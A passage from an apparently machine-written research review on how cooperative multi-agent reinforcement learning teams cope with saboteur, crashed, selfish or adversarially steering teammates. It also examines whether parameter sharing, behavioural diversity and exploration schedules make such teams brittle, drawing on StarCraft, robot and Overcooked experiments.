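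The random Stalker lowered the team's reward by 8.9 points, 84% of the drop caused by the trained saboteur. Because the reward also counts damage to enemy units, a team that loses nearly every battle can still receive half the maximum. Win rates exaggerate the change in how well the team fights, because in an even battle a moderate loss of strength can turn an almost certain win into an almost certain defeat.

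The researchers trained a separate saboteur because they didn't trust the team's own value estimates to identify the most harmful action. They point out that joint value networks are trained on the assumption that every agent will always choose its best action, so their estimates of the team's prospects are wrong when one agent doesn't. This optimistic assumption is also in the Q-learning target described earlier.

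The two middle rows of the table don't test this claim, though. QMIX's team value never falls when one agent's value rises, so the action with the lowest value for the Stalker also has the lowest value for the team, except for ties. The two rules should therefore produce nearly the same behavior, and their results differ by about two games in 500. The last row is better evidence, because a saboteur that learned from actual outcomes did more harm than one that relied on the value estimates.

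In replays, the Stalker that always took its lowest-valued action walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed there, even after its team had lost. This left the other four units fighting almost as if they had no fifth, and they won 1% of their games. The trained saboteur also hid, but when its team was nearly beaten it approached the enemy and usually died. It sometimes lured teammates along. It lowered the reward by 1.1 points more than the hiding Stalker did, so what it did besides hiding added only about a tenth to the total loss of reward.

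These results don't show how much of the loss was avoidable. The team lost a fifth of its units, and the study didn't include a team of four trained for such a battle or retrain the remaining four to deal with the deviator.

### What an absent teammate costs

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) come close to supplying the missing comparison in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They took a standard map on which ten Marines face eleven and gave the learning team an eleventh Marine to make the sides equal. The QMIX and MAPPO teams each won all 32 test games. The researchers then trained one Marine as a "traitor" to make the team lose. With the traitor, the QMIX team won 2 of 32 games and the MAPPO team won none.

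On the original map, however, ten trained Marines beat eleven almost every time. The ten loyal Marines could in principle have ignored the traitor and fought like that smaller team, since units in the StarCraft benchmark can't attack their allies. By this comparison, nearly all of the lost wins were avoidable. This slightly overstates how many were, because a traitor, unlike a missing teammate, can get in the way or bring the enemy into the fight early.

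We can't assume the result holds on Lin and colleagues' map, where losing one unit matters more. Under Lanchester's square law, a rule of thumb from military theory, the strength of a group whose members can all fire at once grows with the square of its size. By this rule, ten Marines have 83% of the strength of eleven, but four units have only 64% of the strength of five. Zealots can't all fight at once, so this is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that good tactics must make up for a much larger loss of strength on Lin and colleagues' map.

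In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) chose a map on which the loyal units should be able to win. Four Marines fight three, and one of the four is an adversary, so three loyal Marines face three enemies. They compared an ordinary MAPPO team with two teams that had met adversaries in training. One of these was always told which unit was the adversary, and the other had to infer it from its observations. Each team faced adversaries trained against it, one for each of the four positions and each of five training seeds.

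Both prepared teams scored close to the maximum of 20, while the ordinary team fell well short. The teams faced different adversaries, but if training found the worst one for the informed team, that team would do at least as well with the adversary that defeated the ordinary team. In that case, almost all of the ordinary team's loss was avoidable. The second prepared team did about as well as the informed one, so having to identify the adversary lowered its score only slightly. Preparation also didn't noticeably lower the score when all four units cooperated.

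Replays suggest that the ordinary team's Marines lacked two skills that the prepared teams had learned. They didn't concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, and they didn't step back out of range when they were weak, a tactic known as kiting. A team of four may beat three enemies without these skills, in which case training does little to teach them. An absent or useless fourth Marine then exposes a weakness the other three already had.

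In some tasks, training can protect less of the return. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, two agents play 100 rounds in which they must choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. If one agent is an adversary that acts to make the pair fail, the other can do no better than choose at random, however well it has trained. The pair then loses half the rounds, for a return of 50.

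### Crashed teammates

Studies of accidental failure have less uniform results. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) begins with an example in which part of the loss from a crash is clearly avoidable. Two agents on a 10-by-10 grid have to touch two buttons within 20 steps. They lose a point for each step without a touch and gain 5 for each button. A pair trained with QMIX learned to split the work, with each agent taking the shortest path to the nearer button. When one agent stood still for the whole episode, the other touched its own button and then wandered around until time ran out. An agent trained with crashes went on to the second button.

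Zhao and colleagues say the healthy agent fails because it observes only its own location and can't see that its partner has crashed. But the agent could handle a crash without detecting it, by always going on to the second button after touching the first. This is harmless with a working partner, because the game ends as soon as the partner arrives, and it would have earned at least 5 more points with the crashed one. QMIX didn't learn this behavior because it never affected the return in training, where the state in which an agent has touched its own button and its partner is long overdue is off-path.

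In StarCraft, the same researchers let each unit crash with a fixed probability $\alpha$ at the start of a battle and act randomly until the end. They report win rates for $\alpha$ of 1%, 5% and 10%. These figures mix battles with and without crashes, but we can roughly separate them. In a team of $n$ units, a share $(1-\alpha)^n$ of battles has no crash, so the reported win rate is

$$w(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)^n\,w_0+\big[1-(1-\alpha)^n\big]\,w_1,$$

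where $w_0$ is the win rate without a crash and $w_1$ the win rate with at least one. The results at 1% and 10% determine both unknowns if $w_1$ is the same at the two crash rates. That isn't quite true, since several crashes in one battle are more common at 10%. For the ordinary team, though, the solution predicts the reported results at 5% to within about two points on all four maps.

| Map | Ordinary QMIX, no crash | Ordinary QMIX, at least one crash | Trained with crashes, no crash | Trained with crashes, at least one crash |
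|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 Stalkers vs. 5 Zealots** | 68% | 26% | 90% | 51% |
| **3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side** | 92% | 7% | 94% | 20% |
| **8 Marines vs. 5 Zealots** | 98% | 52% | 96% | 70% |
| **8 Stalkers vs. 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots** | 92% | 51% | 97% | 52% |

The second row, with equal sides and a drop from 92% to 7%, resembles the map of Lin and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues designed the last two maps so that a crash wouldn't change the balance of strength much, and on those maps the ordinary team still won about half of its battles when at least one unit acted randomly. A random teammate therefore doesn't always ruin a centrally trained team, and the damage depends heavily on how much strength the team has to spare.

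The improvement from crash training is a lower limit on the avoidable loss, because the best response must do at least as well as the crash-trained teams. On the equal map, the ordinary team lost 85 points to crashes, and crash training recovered 13 of them. It recovered 18 of 46 points with eight Marines and almost none with eight Stalkers. The avoidable share could be much higher, because the crash-trained units had to cope with any number of crashed teammates and trained for only 2 million steps.

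On the first map, crash training raised the win rate by about 25 points in battles with a crash and by about 22 points in battles without one. Most of the gain seems to come from fighting better in general, so testing only with crashed units could easily make it look like robustness. The underlying results are also noisy, with standard deviations of up to nearly 16 points across five training runs, and the researchers used a search to pick the best settings for the crash-trained team. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also reports more robust teams on four benchmarks after training with malfunctions at critical moments.

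Across these comparisons, nearly all of the loss is avoidable when the loyal units are strong enough to win alone, but in other cases nobody has been able to show that any of it is.

### Withholding help and steering the others

A hiding Stalker harms its team by not fighting, but a teammate could also do harm by changing what the others do. The two are hard to tell apart from a win rate. The difference matters because the others have to change their behavior when a teammate is absent, but may have to resist changing it when a teammate is misleading them.

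Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, built an attack around the second kind of harm. The attacker controls one member of a MAPPO team. It can't read the other agents' networks and can influence them only through its own behavior. It receives a reward when the team fails and a bonus for moving each teammate toward a target action. A second learning agent picks the targets, looking for the combination of teammates' actions that would hurt the team most.

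The researchers tested the attack on ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines that start scattered around an indoor arena and have to gather in one place. The robots learned in simulation and then ran with frozen policies. Under the older attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine left the group and gathered with the hostile robot instead. Over ten physical trials per attack, the new attack kept the robots significantly farther apart than any other ($p<0.05$).

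A hostile robot separates more of the team if even one teammate follows it. Ten robots form 45 pairs. If the hostile robot stays away from the other nine, 9 pairs are separated. If one teammate goes with it, 16 are. The others can't prevent the loss of the first 9 if the hostile robot stays out of reach, but the additional 7 result from the follower's choice. The follower was probably doing what it learned in training, since robots learn to gather by moving toward each other.

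This is the clearest physical evidence of steering, but it comes from one task, and only one robot went astray while eight still found each other. Li and colleagues also tried the attack on six StarCraft maps and six tasks in which several agents control the joints of a simulated body. It did more damage than the competing attacks in 10 of the 12. Replays from a map with ten Marines against eleven show some of the loyal Marines taking a detour at the start, so the team met the enemy in two separate groups. Those who had arrived then shot at different enemies instead of concentrating their fire.

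Losing an ally might by itself explain the raw scores, since nine Marines could lose to eleven without being misled. It doesn't explain the differences between attacks, because every attack took away the same unit. With the weight of the influence bonus set to zero, the attacker simply minimizes the team's success. On both tasks where the researchers varied the weight, a moderate bonus made the attack more effective. If influencing teammates did no harm, the bonus would only distract the attacker, though it may also have worked partly by making the attacker explore more.

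A cleaner test leaves the team complete. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* by adding hostile bystanders that belong to no side and take no part in the task. The bystanders cut win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps, and by 80% and 40% in two driving simulations. Every team member kept working, so all of this harm came through the shared surroundings. This harm isn't quite the same as steering, since a bystander can block a car that is making no mistake, and the study has no best response to show how much of it the victims could have avoided. On one of the maps the "team" was a single Marine, so at least some of this vulnerability has nothing to do with relying on teammates.

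Random units can also affect how their teammates act. In a battle with eight Marines, Zhao and colleagues saw a healthy Marine stop acting sensibly when another began to move at random. Marines trained with crashes didn't have this problem, perhaps because they had encountered such behavior in training.

Li and colleagues describe more elaborate cases from their four-Marine battles. One adversary moved down the map and drew two teammates away with it, leaving a single Marine to face three enemies. This happened with teams trained using MADDPG and a variant of it meant to be robust. In another battle, the adversary advanced as if to help. Two Marines at half health fell back to make the enemy chase them, which is normally a good tactic when an ally is coming, and a badly injured third Marine died in the open. This team had trained against adversaries but could not keep track of which teammate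 was one, and it mistakenly interpreted the adversary's movements as those of a cooperative partner.

### How the failure differs from other attacks

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that steering does not fully explain how a traitor harms its team. Their traitor hid behind the team while the others attacked as they normally would, without the confusion that steering alone would cause. Once all its teammates were dead, it walked forward and died too, much like the saboteur of Lin and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also report that the traitor's actions affected its teammates' decisions.

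They compared this with two attacks that don't replace a teammate. One slightly distorted what the agents observed during the battle. The other flipped the sign of the highest 10% of rewards during training.

| | QMIX, 5 vs. 5 | MAPPO, 5 vs. 5 | QMIX, 11 vs. 11 | MAPPO, 11 vs. 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Distorted observations** | 9% | 66% | 0% | 31% |
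| **Flipped training rewards** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **One traitor** | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Agents with distorted observations still tried to fight, but their actions became chaotic and they stopped working together. Agents trained on flipped rewards ran away from the enemy because they had been penalized for damaging it. Loyal units with a traitor on their team did not flee or act chaotically. They seem to have failed in large part because they kept following a plan for eleven units when only ten were carrying it out.

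MAPPO withstood distorted observations much better than QMIX. Guo and colleagues suspect that the central network used in training explains the difference, since both methods use the same networks to choose actions. But the traitor defeated both methods almost completely, so whatever protected MAPPO from bad observations did not protect it from a bad teammate. The table is weak evidence about the effect of central information itself, because it has only 32 games per cell and does not include independent learners.

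Distorting agents' observations can still show how much their coordination depends on seeing the situation the same way. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) describes small disturbances designed to make the agents' views inconsistent, for example so that each sees a different enemy as the weakest. In several tasks, these disturbances did at least as much harm as attacks that used a copy of the agents' policies.

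### Selfish and slightly unreliable teammates

Most of these deviators act at random all the time or try only to make the team fail. A selfish teammate is a milder case. *Learning to Contest* (2026) tested teams of six with free-riders that learned how best to exploit each team's cooperation. It measures their success with a ratio that approaches 1 when they can gain nothing extra. Free-riders reached 1.8 to 2.2 with agents trained against fixed defectors, but only about 1.2 to 1.5 with agents trained against a defector that kept learning. The team's response evidently determined much of what a free-rider could gain, although the ratio does not measure the team's loss.

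Exploitation was also worst with a single free-rider. With two or more, the ratio fell to about 1, because fewer cooperating agents produced less for the free-riders to exploit. More deviators don't necessarily mean more exploitation, even if the team earns less.

The best evidence on slightly unreliable teammates comes from the large study by Li and colleagues, which covered robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic signals and power grids. In it, a single disturbed agent still followed its own policy 80% of the time. They found that under mild disturbances, teams that scored higher in normal conditions also tended to score higher when disturbed, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. A high training score is therefore some evidence that a team can cope with a teammate that occasionally slips, but much weaker evidence that it can cope with one that has stopped cooperating.

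The experiments also revealed cases where the policy failed to distinguish between similar histories that called for slightly different responses. This is consistent with the theoretical concern that a network will treat a teammate that has stopped helping as if it were about to help.

MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions and MAPPO with disturbed observations, but in 9 of the 18 tasks, settings such as learning rates and network size explained more of the variation than the algorithm did. A combination of favorable settings raised the average return by 35% under disturbance and by 53% in normal conditions, so the better-tuned teams may well have lost at least as much to a disturbance as before, even though they scored higher. As with the crash-trained Stalkers, the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the teams responded better to a bad teammate.

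## Whether parameter sharing spreads one weakness across the team

When one member of a team deviates, the others can sometimes limit the damage if one or two of them respond well. But many developers give all the agents the same neural network, with the same weights. If that network responds badly to a deviating teammate, all the remaining agents may respond badly at once.

### One network for every agent

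With parameter sharing, each agent still feeds its own observations into the shared network and acts on the resulting output, so the agents can act separately after training. In the simplest version, though, two agents with the same observation have the same probability of taking each action, so they can't reliably take different roles. The usual remedy is to add an *agent indicator*, a number that identifies the agent, to each agent's observation.

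Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an indicator removes this restriction in principle. If $\pi_i^*(a\mid\omega)$ is the probability that agent $i$'s best policy gives to action $a$ after observation $\omega$, the shared policy can simply be

$$\pi(a\mid\omega,i)=\pi_i^*(a\mid\omega).$$

No two agents give the network the same input, so one function can contain any set of separate policies. This only shows that a suitable shared policy exists, and training may not find it, though Terry and colleagues describe the argument as a proof of convergence to optimal policies. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) placed four agents at a crossing with food at the end of each of four corridors. A shared network with an indicator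 could learn several roles, but it learned more slowly and got less reward than a team whose policies had to differ by a minimum amount.

Parameter sharing is attractive mainly because it provides more data. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) notes that it multiplies the size of each training batch by the number of matching agents. On MMM2, a StarCraft map with several types of unit, Yu and colleagues got a win rate of 91% from MAPPO with sharing and 13% without it. On the easier map 2s3z, the rates were 100% and 99%. However, *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023) found that sharing seemed to lower the return on MMM2, so the effect apparently depends on other details of training.

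### How one mistake could become everyone's

Sharing could make a team brittle in four steps:

1. A teammate behaves in a way that never came up in training.
2. The shared network misreads this behavior, for instance as that of a teammate who is about to help.
3. The other agents use the same weights, so those in similar situations make the same mistake at the same time.
4. No agent is left to compensate.

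*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the same risk for language-model agents that share a single model. These agents can all fail on the same input, so having several offers less protection than it seems to.

Suppose each of four agents mishandles a certain kind of situation with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, all four fail with probability $0.1^4=0.0001$. If their errors are identical, all four fail with probability 0.1, which is a thousand times as high.

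But the average number of mistakes is 0.4 in both cases. Identical weights only make the mistakes coincide, and how much harm this does depends on how many agents have to respond correctly:

| Correct responses the team needs | Chance of team failure, independent errors | Chance of team failure, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| **At least 1 of 4** | 0.01% | 10% |
| **At least 2 of 4** | 0.37% | 10% |
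| **At least 3 of 4** | 5.2% | 10% |
| **All 4** | 34% | 10% |

Identical errors are far worse than independent ones when a single robot can take over a broken robot's post, but they are better when all four robots have to retreat together, because at least one of four independent agents will often get it wrong. Sharing a weakness across the team should therefore do harm mainly in tasks where a few agents can make up for the rest.

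Real teams fall between these two extremes. Agents that share weights still have different observations, and often different indicators, so one may make a mistake that another avoids. Separate networks aren't independent either, because they trained in the same games. If the fifth unit fought properly in every training battle, the other four networks have had no practice with one that doesn't.

Even networks from separate training runs often share weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found that image disturbances designed to fool one game-playing policy also weakened policies trained with other algorithms, though usually by less. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), more than 78% of the states that caused one policy for a simulated robot to fail also caused each of the robot's other policies to fail. For another robot,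 the states that caused one of the policies to fail rarely did so for the others.

Results from language models give a rough idea of how much separate networks might help. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that forecasting agents' errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2.

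To apply these correlations to the team of four, suppose that with probability $c$ the agents all succeed or fail together, and that otherwise their errors are independent. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then $c$, and the chance that all four fail is

$$0.1\,c+0.0001\,(1-c).$$

This gives 6.8% for a correlation of 0.68 and 4.0% for 0.40. Using different models would prevent about two fifths of the joint failures, compared with more than 99% if errors were independent. Team play is very different from forecasting, so the exact figures don't apply there. Networks trained in the same games could be more alike than different language models, or less alike if they learned different roles.

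### What one network can learn from every role

Parameter sharing could also make a team less brittle. A shared network learns from every agent's experience, so it covers more states than a network trained on only one agent's. If agent 3 breaks down and agent 2 has to take its place, a shared network has already been trained on acting from agent 3's position, while a separate network for agent 2 may not have been.

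An agent indicator can undo this advantage. A shared network may learn to defend the goal only when the indicator is set to "agent 5". If so, agent 2 won't defend it when agent 5 breaks down. The pooled data also lacks any experience that no agent had, such as fighting alongside a broken unit.

Teams can be brittle even without parameter sharing. Lanctot and colleagues' laser tag agents each had their own network, but lost up to 72% of their return when paired with partners from other training runs. Sharing could still make the problem worse or better.

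### What 82,620 experiments found

The study by Li and colleagues has the broadest evidence on parameter sharing. They trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on 18 tasks. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that updates the agents' policies one after another, in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Li and colleagues varied 15 training settings one at a time, which gave 34 configurations, and used five random seeds for each.

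They tested every team under normal conditions and under 13 kinds of disturbance. Six kinds changed what the agents observed, six changed their actions, and one changed features of the environment, such as the size of obstacles. The disturbances to observations and actions were random, chosen to do the most harm at each step, or trained to do harm over time, and each type affected either one agent or all of them.

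For each disturbance, the researchers measured *robustness*, which is the return during the disturbance, and *resilience*, which is the return after the disturbance ends, when the team starts from the state it was left in. Including the normal test, this makes 27 tests per team, for a total of $5\times27\times18\times34=82{,}620$.

On average, parameter sharing lowered robustness, resilience and the return in normal conditions ($t(161)=7.01$ in a paired test). But when the researchers analyzed the best combination of settings for each task, sharing helped teams of identical agents. They recommend sharing for such teams and separate networks for other teams.

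The test result is weaker than it looks. It covers 162 pairs, which matches 18 tasks times three algorithms times three outcomes. If that is how the pairs were formed, each set of three outcomes comes from the same trained teams, so the pairs aren't independent. According to the study's appendix, HAPPO also doesn't support parameter sharing, so it's unclear what the HAPPO pairs compare. The distinction between identical and different agents is inconsistent too. Traffic control appears in the study both as a task in which agents need different strategies and sharing hurts, and as one in which agents are alike and sharing helps.

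Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why parameter sharing does harm. It makes it harder for agents to learn specialized behavior, and it relies on all agents following the same policy, which makes the team more vulnerable when something disturbs some of them. The second reason is close to the idea of a shared weakness, but the experiments don't isolate it. If it were the main cause, sharing should lower the return more under a disturbance than in normal conditions, especially when agents must respond to a single deviator. But the reported test combines normal and disturbed results, and the study doesn't separately report how sharing affects teams with one disturbed agent.

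Lost specialization would lower the return even when nothing goes wrong, and parameter sharing did lower it in some of the researchers' additional tests with MAPPO. When each agent controlled different joints of a simulated body, sharing reduced the normal return from about 17,300 to 12,300 in one task and from 28,300 to 19,300 in another. But on a StarCraft map with three Marines on each side, it raised the return from 11.6 to 18.6. Changes this large in ordinary performance could easily hide or mimic an effect of sharing on how the team handles a deviating teammate.

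The study also didn't include VDN or QMIX, because many of its tasks require continuous actions. Its average result for parameter sharing may not apply to those two methods.

Li and colleagues conclude that a team's robustness to a disturbance of one agent doesn't predict its robustness to a disturbance of all agents. Their statistical test shows only that correlations between results differ depending on how many agents the disturbances affect, not that the correlation between the one-agent and all-agent results is zero. The disturbances also differed in strength, and the paper describes the single-agent ones inconsistently. According to the main text, they all affected only a fifth of the agent's actions, but according to the appendix, an agent trained to do harm did so at every step. Either way, adding a little noise to every agent is a poor substitute for testing a team with one bad teammate.

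The researchers attribute MADDPG's advantage under disturbed actions to its exploration noise, which lasts throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO also explore, but their policies become more predictable over time, so agents rarely see a teammate make a mistake late in training. Parameter sharing can't explain this difference because the default teams all had separate networks.

Better state coverage is a plausible explanation, and more exploration did improve results for MAPPO and HAPPO. But for MADDPG, the effect of more exploration noise depended on the task. MADDPG also keeps learning from old experience stored in a replay buffer, which may partly explain its advantage.

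Among the other settings, a higher learning rate for the critic than for the actor improved all three outcomes. So did replacing the standard activation function, ReLU, with Leaky ReLU. Two common techniques, generalized advantage estimation (a way of estimating how much better an action was than expected) and PopArt (which rescales the targets of the value function), made results worse on average. Lower discount factors helped in tasks with short episodes. The best combinations of settings also improved the performance of a training method designed for robustness, by 66% under disturbance and 89% in normal conditions.

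A team's robustness kept changing after its normal return had leveled off. Saving the best version of each team instead of the last one raised robustness by 13.6% on average, but normal return by only 2.9%. Some of the gain in robustness was guaranteed, since robustness was one of the criteria for choosing the best version. Still, versions of a team that are almost equally good at the task can evidently respond quite differently to a disturbance, which helps explain why a high training score is a poor guide to robustness.

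### Lost specialization without a deviator

Li and colleagues support their explanation by citing a proof by Kuba and colleagues. The proof uses a game in which an even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1 once. The team earns 1 if everyone in the first half chooses the same number and everyone in the second half chooses the other. Otherwise it earns nothing.

Agents with separate policies can always earn 1. If the agents share a policy and have no indicator, they all choose 1 with the same probability $p$, so their expected return is

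$$2\,p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2}\ \le\ \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

Without an agent indicator, the agents can do no better than choose a number at random, which earns an average of 0.125 with four agents and about 0.002 with ten. An indicator would solve the problem because the shared policy could then output the right number for each agent.

No agent deviates in this game, and adding a deviator reverses the apparent lesson. Suppose four agents with separate policies have learned to choose 0, 0, 1, 1, and the fourth switches permanently to 0. The return drops from 1 to 0, even though the other three could restore it by choosing 1, 1, 0. With a shared random policy, the three remaining agents choose 1, 1, 0 one time in eight, so the average return stays at 0.125. The deviator doesn't lower the shared team's return, but only because the team was already performing so poorly.

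Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that sharing a network can undermine cooperation during training. Their 900 agents each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbors on a grid. When all agents shared one network, cooperation collapsed as exploration increased. Dividing the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network, consistently reduced this collapse. They argue that a network that learns from everyone's exploratory actions has trouble separating cooperative from uncooperative behavior.

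If this also happens in teams with a shared reward, a few unreliable agents in training could spoil every agent's policy. But the agents in this study each maximized their own payoff, and in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma an agent always earns more by defecting. Less cooperation therefore doesn't necessarily mean they learned badly. The study also covered exploration during training, not how finished policies respond to a new partner.

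### Whether diverse teams cope better

Researchers could separate shared weakness from lost specialization by training teams with and without parameter sharing to the same score, replacing one member of each with the same deviator, and comparing the avoidable losses. They could also record whether the remaining agents make mistakes at the same moments. Bettini and colleagues ran fairly similar experiments, but they disturbed something other than a teammate.

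Bettini, Shankar and Prorok compared the same network design with and without parameter sharing in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Two identical robots start at opposite ends of a narrow corridor and can only reach their goals if one gives way. With separate networks, the robots learned this in about 20 rounds of training because each could have a fixed role. With a shared network and no indicator of which robot was which, they needed about 300 rounds and had to work out from their positions and speeds which of them should give way.

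In simulation, the version with separate networks and the version with a shared network both completed all ten runs within 15 seconds. On real robots, the version with separate networks did as well as in simulation, but the version with a shared network completed only 5 of 10 runs within a minute. Inaccurate speed measurements made the robots keep switching roles near the middle of the corridor.

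This is good evidence that sharing can cause coordinated mistakes, because both robots confused their roles together. A teammate that moves strangely might cause the same confusion. However, the robots had no indicator, and adding one could have given them fixed roles despite the shared weights. Fixed roles also have a risk that this experiment doesn't test. A robot that has only learned to give way may keep waiting for a partner that has broken down, while a shared network has at least practiced going first.

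In their later study, Bettini and colleagues varied how much the agents differ. They used a measure that Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) introduced in *System Neural Diversity*. It gives two agents the same observations, measures the distance between their action probabilities, and averages this over all observations and pairs of agents. Agents that share a network without an indicator have a diversity $D$ of zero. To set the diversity to a target $D^*$, the researchers combined a shared policy $\pi_h$ with an individual part $\delta_i$ for each agent:

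$$\pi_i(o)=\pi_h(o)+\frac{D^*}{D}\,\delta_i(o),$$

where $o$ is the observation and $D$ is the current diversity of the individual parts.

In simulated soccer, teams whose players shared all their parameters often learned to have every player chase the ball. Moderately diverse teams learned to pass, and in five-player teams one agent became a goalkeeper. But when players could kick the ball, five-player teams with no limit on diversity failed to learn the task, apparently because their players couldn't share basic skills.

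The best fully shared team and the best diverse team both scored almost every time against the opponents they had trained with. When they played each other 10,000 times, the diverse team won 50.6% of the matches and had more of the ball. The researchers suggest that its diverse players produced more varied training data, which prepared it better for an unfamiliar opponent. The diverse team may also have just been better at soccer, and both teams' training scores were too close to perfect to show the difference.

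In another test, players of three different sizes and speeds started in a new formation. The diverse team kept its roles. The players that shared all their parameters had learned to infer their roles from their starting positions, and in the new formation they all followed the same strategy. Of these results, this is the closest to a single misreading affecting the whole team, though an indicator might have prevented it here too.

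Bettini and colleagues also tested recovery from a repeated disruption. Two linked robots of different sizes had to pass through two gaps in a wall. When one gap became too narrow for the larger robot, both the shared and the diverse team fell to about 50% success. The diverse team learned to send the larger robot through the larger gap, but the shared team never did. After 200 rounds of training with the narrow gap widened again, the researchers narrowed it again. The diverse team still succeeded, while the shared team failed as often as before. A diverse team can therefore retain a skill it doesn't currently need, but this isn't evidence that diversity improves retention, because the shared team had never learned the skill. The diverse team also had 600 rounds to practice with the narrow gap, whereas a team with frozen policies gets no practice when a teammate breaks down.

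How much diversity is useful depends on the task. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, prove that for many types of team reward, a convexity test determines whether diverse agents can earn more reward than identical ones. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that adjusts diversity during training based on the team's performance. If all teammates cooperate in training, though, such a method would tune diversity to suit a working team, and that amount may not be the most helpful when one member fails.

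Specialization could even make a single failure more damaging. The soccer team's goalkeeper behaved very differently from its teammates and tended to move toward its own goal even when the researchers gave it their observations. If the goalkeeper broke down, the team would lose the only player that had learned to guard the goal.

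## Experiments that change which situations agents see in training

If the goalkeeper never breaks down in training, its teammates get no practice at covering for it, whether or not they share its weights. Researchers can test whether this lack of practice makes the team brittle by changing only the situations that come up in training and keeping the network and learning method the same. If the team then copes much better with a deviating teammate, lack of practice was at least part of the problem.

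### What exploration shows of a bad teammate

Exploration gives agents practice with a teammate's brief slips, but hardly any with sustained misbehavior. If a teammate acts randomly 5% of the time, the chance of ten random steps in a row is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in 10 trillion. Ten million steps of training should include about 25,000 cases of two random steps in a row and about three cases of five in a row, but probably none of six.

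Many methods explore more at the start. Suppose the share of random actions, $\epsilon$, falls steadily from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps. During this phase, a teammate starts a run of ten random steps at roughly 4,800 points. But more than 90% of these come while $\epsilon$ is above 80%, and the other agents usually follow the same schedule, so they are acting mostly at random too. The most useful experience would be ten steps in which the teammate acts randomly while the agent beside it follows its own policy. For two agents, the chance of this is

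$$\epsilon^{10}(1-\epsilon)^{10},$$

which is never more than about one in a million. Over the whole schedule, the expected number of such stretches is about 0.014.

The early data have some value, since Q-learning can also learn from an agent's own random actions. But a team that acts at random rarely gets far into its task, and the early data are eventually discarded. VDN and QMIX usually keep recent experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If the buffer holds the latest 200,000 steps, newer data gradually dilute the exploratory data and fully replace them by step 250,000, which is 2.5% of the way into a ten-million-step run. MAPPO discards its data after each round of updates. MADDPG keeps exploring throughout training, but a constant low level of exploration still produces mostly slips.

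### Rare states and odd partners

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) suggest a related reason for brittleness. Once an agent has found a good way to earn reward, it has no incentive to explore other parts of the task, so it fails when a partner brings it into a state it hasn't seen. For example, they had noticed that trained Overcooked agents sometimes failed because someone had left irrelevant dishes on the counters.

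To look for such failures systematically, they wrote tests similar to software unit tests. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right behavior is obvious to a person. For example, a finished soup may be on a counter, ready to be delivered, or the agent may be blocking the path of a partner that insists on delivering its own soup. In the tests that require memory, the partner stands still or moves randomly, and the agent has to notice this and take over the partner's tasks.

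None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-written planning program scored 86% on the tests with unusual states, 95% on those with unusual partners and 75% on those that require memory, although it had practically no memory. Many of the trained agents' failures were therefore avoidable.

Each of these agents had trained with fixed models of human players, some that imitated recorded games and some that planned. The agents had not learned alongside a changing partner or with central information about one, so agents can evidently be brittle without any joint training.

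Knott and colleagues then started training episodes from states that had come up in games between people. Test scores rose for nearly all combinations of test category and partner model. The reward with ordinary partners stayed about the same for agents trained with imitation models and fell for those trained with planning models. Training with many different partners helped when the partners were imitation models but made no difference or did harm when they were planners. The researchers suspect that the planners differed so much from each other that the task became too hard to learn.

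### Failing with nothing to agree on

Agents can do well with their own partners and badly with others even when they don't rely on conventions. Wolski and colleagues interpret a large gap between self-play and cross-play as a sign of such reliance, but *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) presents a game in which that interpretation is wrong.

In their Button Game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. If she presses button $a$, bulb $2a$ lights up for a cat and bulb $2a+1$ for a dog. Bob sees only the bulb and has to guess the animal. The pair earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. An even-numbered bulb always means a cat, whichever button Alice presses, so the players don't need to agree on a convention.

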